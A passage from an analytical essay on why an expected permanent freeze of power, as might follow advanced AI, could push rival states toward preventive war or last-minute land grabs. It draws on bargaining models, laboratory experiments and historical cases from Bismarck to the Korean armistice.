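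But Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade are especially unlikely between groups with proportional values, which are also the groups most likely to fight. Each such group probably has a very particular best use for every star, and the same use is unlikely to serve both. Having values that look similar doesn't help. Two groups that worship different gods agree that worship matters most, yet each has more to offer an environmentalist than it has to offer the other.

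Threats could also spoil a settlement. If South cares about animals and North doesn't, North can threaten to mistreat animals on its own land unless South pays. Under frozen holdings, strong defences would protect South's borders but wouldn't stop North from carrying out that threat. If South expected centuries of extortion, it might prefer to fight while it could. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats, and that little public writing on them exists, partly because people worry that spreading the idea makes threats more likely.

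Even without threats, some aims that look modest set no limit on how much of a bad thing is worth preventing. A government that wants slavery to exist nowhere would not be satisfied with control of a third of the continent, because slavery could continue in the rest.

### Doubt about whether the freeze will come

All of these calculations assume that the freeze is certain. Suppose instead that it has probability *q*, and that South loses 5 per cent of the continent's value by making a grab, whatever happens afterwards. South keeps land worth 12 per cent if holdings then freeze, but North soon takes the land back if they don't. South gains on average only if 0.12*q* is more than 0.05, which means that the freeze has to be more than about 42 per cent likely.

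No forecast comes close to settling whether the chance is above or below that figure. In his essay on lock-in for Forethought, MacAskill expects that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century. He also thinks it reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will have extremely long-lasting effects. Neither judgement gives South the probability that holdings will freeze in ten years.

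South may be able to find out more before it acts. If it could wait a year and learn for certain whether the freeze was coming, it would give up the 5 per cent only if the grab was worthwhile. But the opportunity might disappear while it waited.

| Chance of a freeze, % | Gain from acting now, points | Gain from waiting to learn, points | Risk of missing the chance that makes the two equal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
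| 50 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 48 |
| 80 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 18 |
| 95 | 6.4 | 6.65 | 4 |

At 60 per cent, a grab already looks profitable, but South should still wait unless it has nearly an even chance of missing its opportunity.

Economists have studied the same choice in business. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed while the firm learns more, which makes them especially sensitive to risk. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations with reasonable figures that a firm can do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. If South followed that rule, it would want the freeze to be 83 per cent likely before it moved. Starting a war is at least as hard to undo as building a factory, but the opportunity expires when the window closes,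 so the value of waiting falls as that date approaches, and falls faster if a rival might move first.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, consider a state that sees a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly and has no deal to stop it. As in their earlier work, the threatened state waits until its rival seems close to success. Waiting prevents some wars, but it also means that the state decides at the tensest moment and may attack a programme that was further from success than it looked.

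South may also be sure that invention will end but unsure which kind of freeze will follow. With the figures from the earlier example of a secret arms programme, a patient South with proportional values attacks if it thinks frozen power is more than about 23 per cent likely. Evidence that defence will be strong therefore reassures South, even if it doesn't indicate when invention will stop.

### A plateau that arrives slowly

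If invention slows gradually, as MacAskill expects, instead of stopping on a particular day, the best time for a grab changes. Waiting leaves fewer upheavals in which the seized land could be lost again, but stronger defences make it harder to seize.

Suppose the chance that a new invention will undo a conquest is 50 per cent in the first decade and halves each decade after that, while the chance that an attack succeeds also falls. A party that waits is then less likely to have its conquest undone, but also less likely to succeed in its attack.

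| Date of attack | Chance it succeeds, % | Chance the gain then lasts, % | Chance of a lasting gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 29 | 17 |
| In 10 years | 50 | 58 | 29 |
| In 20 years | 30 | 77 | 23 |
| In 30 years | 10 | 88 | 9 |

On these figures, a party that cares only about permanent gains should wait ten years, even though its attack would be more likely to succeed today. A slow plateau therefore gives rivals some time to negotiate. It doesn't make them safe, because both can make the same calculation, and a party that expects an attack in year ten has a reason to strike in year nine.

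The parties would also find it hard to tell when the plateau had arrived. If important inventions come at random about once a decade, there is a 14 per cent chance of seeing none in a given twenty years. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that invention had ended would raise that to about 45 per cent after twenty years without one. Waiting for better information is worth much less if it arrives too late to use, and by then the defences might be complete and the window shut.

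### When the deadline is false

If South starts a war because it wrongly expects a permanent freeze of power, the war is as destructive as it would be if the freeze were real. South also gains less, because North can later recover what it lost.

Such mistakes would be common even among sensible governments. If South grabs land whenever it thinks the freeze is just over 42 per cent likely, and its estimates are accurate on average, about 58 per cent of its grabs will be for nothing. The mistakes become more common when South has less to lose by acting. If it can use sabotage and lose 2 points instead of 5, a 17 per cent chance of a freeze is enough to justify an attack, and five in six attacks made at that threshold will be for nothing. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that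 are not arming.

North might mobilise even if it thinks a permanent freeze is absurd, because it thinks South's leaders believe in one and are about to act. To prevent this, somebody would have to persuade South's leaders that invention will continue for centuries, and then persuade North that those leaders had changed their minds. Persuading only North that invention will continue would not help, because North would still expect South to act.

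### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be ahead

An agreement can be easier to reach when the parties don't know which of them will come out ahead. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before the house burns down, but nobody will insure it afterwards. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued in 2018 that most parties would benefit from a scheme that shared some of the gains from advanced AI, since nobody knew who would develop it first.

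In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a lead so large that the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. Each would accept any deal that gave it more than that, and an equal split would give it 5,000.

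The room for a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. At even odds, 98 per cent of the resources remain after giving each side the least it would accept. When one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, 60 per cent remain, and at 99 per cent only 9 per cent remain. So if a test next year will show that one side has a 90 per cent chance, but nobody knows which, waiting for the result will shrink the room for a deal by more than a third of the total resources.

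Delay hurts the trailing side more than the leader, so the leader has some reason to hold out. But the trailing side can offer the leader a larger share for signing at once, and both gain. By this reasoning, the best time for a deal is always as soon as possible.

How much the rivals gain from sharing depends heavily on how much they dislike risk. If twice as many units were always worth twice as much to them, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth the same to each as a certain 5,000, and both would want everything there was. They would then gain from sharing only what they saved by not racing or fighting.

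The agreement also has to last after the uncertainty that made it attractive is gone. Once one side knows it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break its word. Moorhouse's paper suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and punish small breaches before either could win outright. It compares this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. A more modest deal might cover only the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But a fixed term creates another closing window, since both sides may race to be stronger when the talks reopen. The agreement may also collapse before then.

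Parties that sign early also do so before they know what they are giving up. When the Russian government handed out vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. A government that came to feel similarly cheated would look for a way out of the treaty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the forum post that introduced Moorhouse's paper, suggested agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to interpret them later. That would reduce regret, but the stronger side could also reinterpret a vague promise more easily.

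### When both sides expect to come out ahead

Moorhouse assumes that the rivals agree on the odds. Governments often disagree, and each may think it is more likely to win. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) describes how such optimism prevents lawsuits from settling. If the plaintiff rates its chance of winning higher than the defendant does, and the gap is large enough to outweigh the legal costs, no payment satisfies both and they go to trial.

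The federations can face the same problem. Suppose each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything. Each then wants at least 54 per cent of the continent, so no treaty can satisfy both. Their estimated chances add up to 120 per cent, 20 points more than is possible. At this level of destruction, an excess of about eleven points is enough to rule out peace between parties with proportional values, just as a shift of eleven points was in the earlier model.

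Unlike optimism about a war today, optimism about future bargaining power can lead both sides to wait. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, model two people dividing a dollar whose bargaining power will change until a certain date and then stay constant, much as in a permanent freeze. Each expects to have three-quarters of the power on that date. If a dollar then is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar now, waiting is worth more than 50 cents today to each of them, so no split today can satisfy both. They settle when the date arrives, because neither can expect to gain more power after that.

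Simsek and Yildiz see the same pattern in American politics, citing a finding that between 1947 and 1990 Congress passed 25 per cent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. They also find that an uncertain deadline causes less delay than a definite one. Yildiz reports that even stubborn optimists usually settle quickly when they have neither a deadline nor a chance to learn who is stronger. An expected freeze can provide both, giving the parties two reasons to wait.

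This kind of waiting can keep the peace between armed rivals for a while, because neither federation wants a preventive war if both expect to be stronger in ten years. Under frozen power, they could settle once they knew how strong each was, though one would get much less than it expected. Under frozen holdings, waiting is more dangerous, because both will want to fight if they still expect to win in the last month before the freeze.

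It would be worse if both sides were pessimistic. If the armies are equal today but each side expects its own chance of winning to fall to 30 per cent, each foresees a peace that leaves it at most 37 per cent of the continent. Fighting now is worth 45 per cent to each, so both want to attack if they care mostly about the future. Each would be relieved to learn that the other also expects to grow weaker.

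How optimistic the parties can be and still reach a deal again depends on what they value. With Moorhouse's figures, the least each side would accept instead of racing is as follows.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance, % | Least share if values are proportional, % | Least share if each tenfold gain counts equally, % |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 75 | 75 | 10 |
| 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 95 | 95 | 63 |

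If two rivals value a share in proportion to its size, and both are even slightly overconfident about winning, no split will satisfy them both unless the race itself would cause losses. If they instead value each tenfold increase in their share equally, they could still accept an equal split when each gives itself a 90 per cent chance of winning. They might not sign it straight away, though, because each would expect the other to become less confident after the next year's news.

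## Whether people and states act on closing windows

So far the two federations have always done whatever benefited them most, but real people are less predictable. Experimenters have put students in a position much like South's, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether governments in that position attack.

### Laboratory tests

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) turned Fearon's model of one last shift in power into a game for 72 students. On each turn, one student proposed how to split a dollar. The other, the responder, could accept or start a lottery whose winner took the whole dollar on that turn and every later one. The lottery cost each player 20 cents. The responder had a 70 per cent chance of winning if the lottery started on the first turn but only a 30 per cent chance if it started later, which put the responder in South's position.

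After each turn, a computer decided at random whether the game would go on. Half the students played with a 30 per cent chance of another turn, and half with a 70 per cent chance. In the 70 per cent game, a responder who fought at once could expect $2.13, while the best peace the proposer had reason to keep was worth $1.56. Every responder should therefore have fought on the first turn. In the 30 per cent game, an opening offer of 73 cents should have been enough to keep the peace.

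Each student played eleven opponents, then a second series of eleven. In the first series, the length of the game made no overall difference. Responders rejected 54 per cent of opening offers in the longer game and 55 per cent in the shorter one. In the second series they rejected 63 and 51 per cent, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twelve. The effect was much clearer for generous offers. In the second series, responders rejected 61 per cent of offers of at least 70 cents in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one.

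People seem to fight more when they have more future to lose, but they may need some practice first. A government facing a permanent freeze would get no practice, so the first series is the better comparison. Even in that series, responders rejected generous offers more often in the longer game (43 per cent of the time) than in the shorter one (24 per cent).

The experiment provides little evidence about how people act when the stakes are permanent or very long-lasting, because the longer game ran for 3.3 turns on average and the shorter one for 1.4.

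In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a simpler game with 470 students in Nanjing. The game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. In the standard version, the declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second, and fighting cost each player 5 tokens. A first-stage fight was for all 20 tokens, so it was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player. Accepting an offer instead would probably bring 10 at most, because the rising player could give no more than that in the first stage and had no reason to give anything in the second.

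Abbink and his colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Early fights, % | Early fights after an offer of all 10 tokens, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | War | 56.6 | 46.8 |
| Smaller shift in power (70 to 30) | Peace | 41.0 | 25.1 |
| Binding promises about the second stage | Peace | 44.3 | – |
| Two minutes of chat beforehand | War | 28.9 | 23.1 |
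| Same partner for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4 | 32.5 |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8 | 65.2 |

A smaller shift, a higher cost of fighting and binding promises all reduced fighting among the students, as the theory predicts. But their behavior was far from the theory's exact prediction that everyone would fight in some versions and nobody in others. The cost of fighting mattered most. When fighting cost each player 1 token, nearly three-quarters of declining players attacked. At that cost, a fight destroyed a tenth of the prize, the same proportion as in most of the examples with North and South.

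Surprisingly, letting players chat roughly halved the number of fights, even though nothing they wrote was binding. Chat also did better than promises the computer enforced. One reason is that in 42 per cent of the games with binding promises, rising players offered less than the 11 tokens needed to make peace worthwhile. Players who could chat often agreed on an even split of the 20 tokens instead.

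These results are encouraging, but the declining player had very little to gain by fighting. In the standard version, an early attack earned that player one token more than the best peaceful outcome, and a token was worth about three American cents. A party choosing between 45 per cent of a continent forever and 37 per cent forever might be harder to persuade. The rising player also could not attack, so the declining player did not have to fear a first strike.

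### How often windows lead to war

In *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that states seldom act on such windows. Germany in 1905 fits his argument. Russia, France's main ally, had just lost a war to Japan and was facing a revolution, so it was in no condition to help France. Germany picked a quarrel with France over Morocco but did not attack.

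Van Evera thinks windows matter much more than this. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of real or imagined windows. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that the states that start the largest wars are typically dominant military powers that expect a deep and lasting decline.

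Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Lebow asks whether states attack when they have the chance. Van Evera thinks windows also make declining states take bigger risks in a crisis, put less trust in agreements and rush their diplomacy. A government can do all of this without deciding to start a war.

In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) tried to estimate how common such wars are. He used existing databases to sort the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 by which side attacked first and which side wanted to overturn the status quo. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that was not, because a contented state would have little other reason to attack. There were 15 such wars. In another 53, a discontented state attacked a contented one, and he counted these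 as ordinary aggression.

That left eleven wars in which both sides were discontented or both were content. Preemptive and preventive wars make up 19 per cent of the total without these eleven and 33 per cent with them. To narrow this range, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. Attackers had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power in the 15 clear preemptive and preventive wars, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary aggressors. Adding the eleven doubtful wars to the 15 clear ones raised the average only to 48 per cent, about what one would expect if eight of the eleven were preemptive or preventive. That would make 23 such wars out of 79, or 29 per cent.

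The estimate is less reliable than it looks. A weak attacker isn't necessarily a preventive one, since a declining state has good reason to strike while it is still stronger. The rules also leave out any state that is both greedy and in decline, as Japan was in 1941. And they classify the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive, an oddity Lindley himself points out. He chose not to correct such cases by hand, in case anyone thought he was manipulating the results.

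Lindley's databases could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones either. Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars among 67 since 1815, though Van Evera disputes his count. If Reiter is roughly right, most of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive.

A larger difficulty is that Lindley's 29 per cent is a share of wars, so it doesn't show how often states act on closing windows. If states fought 23 wars because of closing windows, the figure would be the same whether they had 46 such windows and acted on half of them, or had 2,300 and acted on one in a hundred.

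Nobody knows how many windows there have been, because the unused ones leave few records. If a cabinet never considered an attack, its minutes won't mention one. The political scientist Graham Allison tried to count both the rivalries that ended in war and those that didn't. Abbink and colleagues cite his finding that war followed in 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. But historians are more likely to remember a rivalry if it ended in war, so the true proportion is probably lower.

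Records of wars that did happen can also mislead. A government that has started a war has reason to claim that a closing window left it no choice, so the records may overstate how often closing windows cause wars. They also omit the quiet restraint by rising states that Chadefaux described, which can make shifts in power seem to influence states less than they do.

The best evidence about unused windows comes from governments whose generals asked for a preventive war and didn't get it.

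### Bismarck's objection

After its defeat by Germany in 1871, France recovered quickly. By early 1875 its parliament was working on a law that would add a battalion to every regiment. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone 2016) reports that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, calculated that the law would soon give France another 144,000 soldiers. He thought the French would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that waiting for it would mean 100,000 more German deaths than fighting soon, so he pressed for a preventive war.

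The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, didn't dispute that Germany was losing ground or that it would win if it fought now, but he thought that even a victorious attack would turn most of Europe against a new and still fragile empire. When a Berlin newspaper merely hinted at a preventive attack, the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, told his foreign secretary to explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany.

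In November 1887 Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, asked for a winter attack on Russia. Bismarck refused again, and was prepared to give Austria no help if it attacked Russia on its own. A few months later he told the future Kaiser William II that even a successful war would leave Germany between two defeated neighbours who hated it and were still potentially very strong.

Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox. An attack can succeed on the battlefield and still leave the attacker less secure, because it gives the loser a reason for revenge and alarms everyone else. He finds the same reasoning in Robert Gates, the American defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, who opposed bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Gates thought an attack would delay the programme by only a year or two and guarantee that Iran built nuclear weapons.

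The paradox does not always hold. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, suggests that the invasion of Iraq may have helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programmes, while Iran became no more willing to do so. RAND expects weak states to be easier to frighten, and stronger ones to decide they need better-protected weapons. Bismarck's restraint also had limited effect. France and Russia became allies within four years of his leaving office, although Germany had attacked neither of them since 1871.

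A permanent freeze would weaken one half of Bismarck's objection. Silverstone quotes the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that "in war the result is never final", because a defeated state may find a remedy later. If holdings had frozen soon after the war, France would have had no time to find one, and Germany would not have had to worry about a French recovery in the 1890s.

An attacker near a permanent freeze of power has less to fear from revenge, but its neighbours have more reason to join the war at once. Disraeli could begin with diplomacy in 1875 because Britain would have had many more chances to check Germany. If he had believed that Germany would forever keep whatever it seized that summer, Britain would have had a closing window of its own.

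### Germany in 1914

By 1914 Bismarck was long gone and Moltke's nephew ran the general staff, but the argument for fighting early had changed very little. In July the younger Moltke said that Germany would never again have such a good chance, because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies.

A broader fear, close to the idea of a permanent freeze, lay behind the army's timetable. In an earlier article that Tingley quotes, Van Evera wrote that many Europeans expected the final control of Europe to be decided soon, by war or by peaceful shifts in power. In a popular version of the idea, the new century would belong to a few world powers, such as the British Empire, Russia and the United States, and any country that failed to join them would become permanently insignificant. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired German general, titled a chapter of his best-selling book on the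 next war "World Power or Downfall".

It is hard to show that this belief drove the decisions of July 1914. The men who made those decisions talked mostly about the next two or three years. In 1918 the chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, agreed that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without losing in 1914 but not two years later. Historians disagree about how much he wanted war. Copeland argues that German leaders deliberately brought on a major war before Russia grew too strong, while Van Evera argues that the chancellor only accepted the risk of one.

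They had an alternative in a proposal known as "Halt in Belgrade", under which Austria would have occupied the Serbian capital and stopped there while the powers negotiated. By 29 July both the British government and the Kaiser supported the idea, and the next day the Russian foreign minister backed something similar. Then Russia mobilised, and Germany followed. According to Van Evera, Russia, the rising power, hurried to move first partly because its generals knew Germany would rather fight before Russia's build-up was complete.

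Germany did not gain from the war. It defeated Russia and took a huge amount of territory in March 1918, then lost all of it in November. Nobody knows what would have happened if Germany had waited, and a Russia that finished its programme might have been as dangerous as Moltke feared. But the belief that one war would settle control of Europe was wrong. Germany dominated the continent again by the summer of 1940, and was in ruins five years later.

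### Japan in 1941

In 1941, Japan's leaders thought they had only months left to act. The United States had cut off their oil that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could not match. In early September the naval chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told his colleagues that Japan still had a chance of winning a war. But he said Japan was getting weaker while its enemy grew stronger, and that it would eventually be unable to survive.

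Japan's leaders expected their country's dependence on the United States to become permanent. A settlement would have meant giving up much of what Japan had conquered in China, and Van Evera reports that they expected the United States to break any agreement once Japan had become weaker. This is nearly identical to Fearon's commitment problem.

Japan's leaders also persuaded themselves that if the United States refused their terms in the negotiations, this would prove that it meant to force Japan into submission. This was a poor test, because a government that only wanted Japan out of China would have refused those terms too.

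Japan could have withdrawn from part of China in return for oil. It could also have seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies without attacking any American territory. President Roosevelt would then have had to persuade a reluctant Congress to fight for a Dutch colony. The navy worried that the Americans would attack Japan's supply lines from the Philippines. But hardly anyone could challenge this reasoning, because the navy kept the plan for Pearl Harbor secret even from the Liaison Conference, the government's main decision-making body. Some of its members said after the war that they would have opposed the attack.

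The attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged much of the American battle fleet and united the American public behind fighting until Japan was defeated. In August 1945 Japan surrendered and lost its whole empire. This is one of the clearest historical cases of Silverstone's paradox. Within a generation, Japan was rich and safe while relying on the United States for its defence, though it first had to survive the war, the atomic bombs and an occupation.

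### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 was a clear example of a closing window, because people knew it would not last. RAND reports that many recognized the opportunity. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, said the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow rejected international control of atomic weapons. In June 1948 the staff and students of the Air War College concluded that war before the Soviet Union had the bomb seemed to be the only way to give the United States lasting security. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others wanted to use the monopoly to force Soviet concessions, even at the risk of war.

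The opponents of preventive war were more influential than its supporters. Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, thought that the world's people would never tolerate such a war and that Americans were quite unsuited to conquest. John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, said it would endanger America's own free institutions.

President Truman never seriously considered preventive war as a policy. In April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet test, he approved a strategy document that firmly rejected it. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called that August for the United States to become "the first aggressor for peace", Truman reprimanded him. The air force removed a general who had boasted to a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman's diary shows that he thought about giving Stalin a nuclear ultimatum during the Korean War, but he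 dropped the idea.

Calls for war increased when the Korean War began in 1950, and again after the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb in August 1953. RAND finds no sign that they increased just after the earlier Soviet test that ended the American monopoly. By August 1953 the window was in some ways wider than before. The United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs, while in 1952 the Soviet Union had an estimated 50 and only short-range aircraft to carry them.

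An air force study that month warned that the United States would soon be in a "militarily unmanageable" position. In May 1954 a group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that the country should consider deliberately starting a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs could seriously threaten it. Eisenhower, who worried about the endless cost of deterrence, raised the idea of war several times himself and said he was not being facetious. But in January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and any act meant to provoke one.

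The Americans expected to permanently lose their safety from atomic attack, and they did. The alternative to preventive war was to contain the Soviet Union, form alliances and threaten retaliation. Allies also made such a war harder to start. When American officials talked to the British in July 1950 about attacking the Soviet Union, they got no support and quickly dropped the idea.

The decision not to attack the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war, turned out well. No strategist in 1950 could have counted on that, and the outcome does not prove that the risk was worth taking. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, or 33 per cent over forty years, peace would still have been the most likely result.

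Waiting has also turned out badly. France could have attacked Germany in 1933, when Hitler was new to power and had a small army. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, later said that the French should have done so, and that the Nazis had got through the dangerous period by keeping their opponents guessing. Hitler talked about peace throughout those years. A rising state that plans to attack later has good reason to look harmless now, so its rivals may find a window hardest to recognise when they most need to act on it.

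### Russia in 2022

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), excerpted on Russia Matters, that the invasion of Ukraine fits the theory of preventive war. In his account, Vladimir Putin feared that Ukraine would join NATO, as the alliance had announced in 2008 it one day would. Once Ukraine was a member, attacking it would mean war with the United States, and American forces might eventually be stationed along nearly 2,300 kilometres of Russia's border. Posen thinks Putin expected this to shift the balance of power irretrievably against Russia.

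Russia's window was closing even though Ukraine had not joined NATO, because NATO countries were arming and training Ukraine's forces. Avril Haines, then the American director of national intelligence, similarly said Putin had thought that force was the best way left to stop Ukraine's integration with the West, and that using it would only become harder.

One objection is that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO. It had no date for joining, and several members opposed admitting it soon. Russia could have kept up the threats that had helped to keep Ukraine out for fourteen years, or settled for a long delay. Posen replies that NATO was building so many other ties with Ukraine that the lack of a formal membership plan would not have reassured Moscow much. This explains why Russia was worried, but not why it would have to invade that year if it expected the loss to be ten or fifteen years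 away.

Others think Putin wanted Ukraine itself. In a July 2021 essay he argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in 2022 his army tried to take Kyiv and replace the government, which went well beyond what was needed to keep Ukraine neutral. Finland's case also counts against Posen's argument. Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and Russia did not attack it when it joined NATO in 2023. But most of the Russian army was engaged in Ukraine by then.

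Posen accepts that historians will argue about how to weigh strategy against nationalism. His article doesn't test the theory, because he assumes the theory is right and uses it to interpret incomplete evidence. Until historians can read the Kremlin's records, anybody counting preventive wars should probably list this one as doubtful.

Whether the invasion was worth it for Russia depends partly on what Putin wanted. When Posen's article appeared, Ukraine was still outside NATO and Russia held about a fifth of the country. But Russia had suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties, and Finland and Sweden had joined NATO. The war had also left Ukraine with one of the largest and most experienced armies in Europe, so the invasion backfired if its aim was to keep a hostile military power off Russia's border.

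## Rushes before announced cut-off dates, and rules that prevented them

Germany's leaders in 1914 and Japan's in 1941 had to guess when their windows of opportunity would close, but sometimes everybody knows the date, or at least that it is near, because negotiators are about to sign a ceasefire or officials have announced a new rule. Whoever holds something on that day expects to keep it. These deadlines are the closest thing on record to an expected freeze of holdings, although the losers can sometimes take back what they lost.

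### Villages before the Vietnam ceasefire

In October 1972 the United States and North Vietnam seemed close to a ceasefire that would leave each side's troops where they stood. Communist forces began seizing hamlets about two weeks before they expected the ceasefire to start. South Vietnam's president then rejected the terms, so the ceasefire did not happen and his army had time to drive them out. William Le Gro's *Vietnam from Cease-Fire to Capitulation* (1981), a US Army history, estimates that the Communists lost more than 5,000 soldiers that month in the Mekong Delta alone.

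Communist forces tried again in January 1973, with better timing. The ceasefire was due on the morning of 28 January, and most of the attacks on hamlets began on the 26th or 27th. Large North Vietnamese units tried to pin the South Vietnamese army in its bases while small local units slipped into the hamlets, raised their flags and waited for international observers, who they hoped would confirm that the land was theirs. American officers called the campaign Landgrab 73.

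South Vietnam also tried to seize territory before the ceasefire. Its forces attacked in the delta for twelve days from 15 January. On the morning of the ceasefire, its marines had just fought their way to the mouth of the Cua Viet river, but they could not hold it.

The Communists attacked more than 400 hamlets and were still contesting 23 by 9 February. In the region around Saigon, they contested 144 hamlets in the last week of January and had lost all of them by 7 February. Le Gro puts Communist deaths at over 5,000 nationwide between 28 January and 9 February. These figures came from American and South Vietnamese officers, who may have exaggerated the body count, but control of villages was harder to exaggerate.

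The plan failed because the ceasefire did not stop the fighting. The observers had not arrived, and the South Vietnamese army kept counterattacking. North Vietnamese troops captured Sa Huynh, a small fishing port on the country's only north–south highway, on 27 January but lost it by 16 February. They were outraged, because they had held it "legitimately" when the ceasefire began. If holdings had really frozen on 28 January, they would have kept Sa Huynh and many hamlets. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that last-minute grabs don't work.

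The case also shows how hard such rushes are to time. The October attackers moved too early and had no ceasefire to protect them. The January attackers had only a day or two, so they split into small groups to reach as many places as possible, and most of these groups were too weak to hold what they took.

The United States also rushed weapons to South Vietnam that autumn. It expected the ceasefire terms to limit new arms deliveries, so it shipped about 105,000 tons of equipment between late October and mid-December. North Vietnam was also sending a great deal south, but only to replace its losses. Le Gro thinks it was not worried about the coming limits, presumably because it did not plan to obey them and so had no reason to hurry.

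### The last offensive in Korea

Negotiators in Korea spent much of November 1951 arguing about when to draw the armistice line. Both sides had accepted that it should follow the front, but the Communist side wanted to draw it at once and the United Nations side wanted to wait. General Henry Hodes, a United Nations delegate, argued in a statement in State Department records that nobody could know where the line would run until the armistice was about to be signed.

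General Matthew Ridgway, the UN commander, feared that fixing the line early would amount to a ceasefire and let his opponents stall over everything else. Washington overruled him, and he then told his negotiators in a secret telegram to accept the current front as a provisional line, valid for about a month.

Even the mapping led to a small land grab, which Walter Hermes describes in *The Resumption of Negotiations*, a chapter of the Army's official history. Both sides claimed a hill, so Hodes telephoned the officer on top of it, who confirmed that UN troops were there. The Chinese delegate whispered to an aide, "never mind. It will be ours tonight." An interpreter overheard him and the UN alerted the troops, but Chinese forces took the hill anyway, and Hodes had to move the line.

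The two sides agreed on the line on 27 November, and the front went quiet. According to a U.S. Army history of the war's last two years, UN casualties fell from about 20,000 in October to fewer than 3,000 a month that winter. The thirty days ran out on 27 December without an armistice, and Korean War Online, which reproduces Hermes's book, records no significant change on the battlefield. The agreement was only part of the reason for the lull, since the UN had already ended its autumn offensive and the Korean winter makes large attacks difficult.

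The early line may also have prolonged the war. Admiral Turner Joy, the chief UN negotiator, later argued that without military pressure the Communist side had no reason to hurry, and that agreeing on the line early had added a full year of war for the United States. The main remaining obstacle was the exchange of prisoners, which might have taken just as long to settle anyway. But his objection applies to any rule that settles ownership before the rest of a deal is done.

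By June 1953 an armistice in the Korean War was close. As the negotiators began to draw the final ceasefire line, Chinese forces attacked near Kumsong, in the centre of the front, and pushed the South Koreans back about three miles. On 13 July six Chinese divisions attacked in the same area. The South Koreans retreated eight miles before they regrouped, and counterattacks won back only part of the ground. The two sides reached agreement on 20 July and signed on the 27th. In the last two months of the war the Communist side gained a few miles of mountains, and about 100,000 Communist and nearly 53,000 UN soldiers were killed, wounded or captured.

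Accounts differ on how much of this was due to the deadline. In the U.S. Army history, Hermes thinks the Chinese generals wanted the best possible ground before the line became fixed, and that their government also wanted to finish the war with something it could call a victory. General Mark Clark, then the UN commander, thought the main aim was to punish South Korea, whose president opposed the armistice and had just released some 25,000 prisoners. In a later chapter, *Finale*, Hermes doubts that the Communist side would have signed before the offensive was over. On 19 July, with the front stable again, the Communist side asked to redraw the line, and officers spent the next few days haggling over hills, some of which both sides claimed to hold.

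Gaining ground was clearly one motive. It can't have been the only one, because Chinese and North Korean troops also attacked outposts inside the future demilitarised zone, which they would have had to leave within days.
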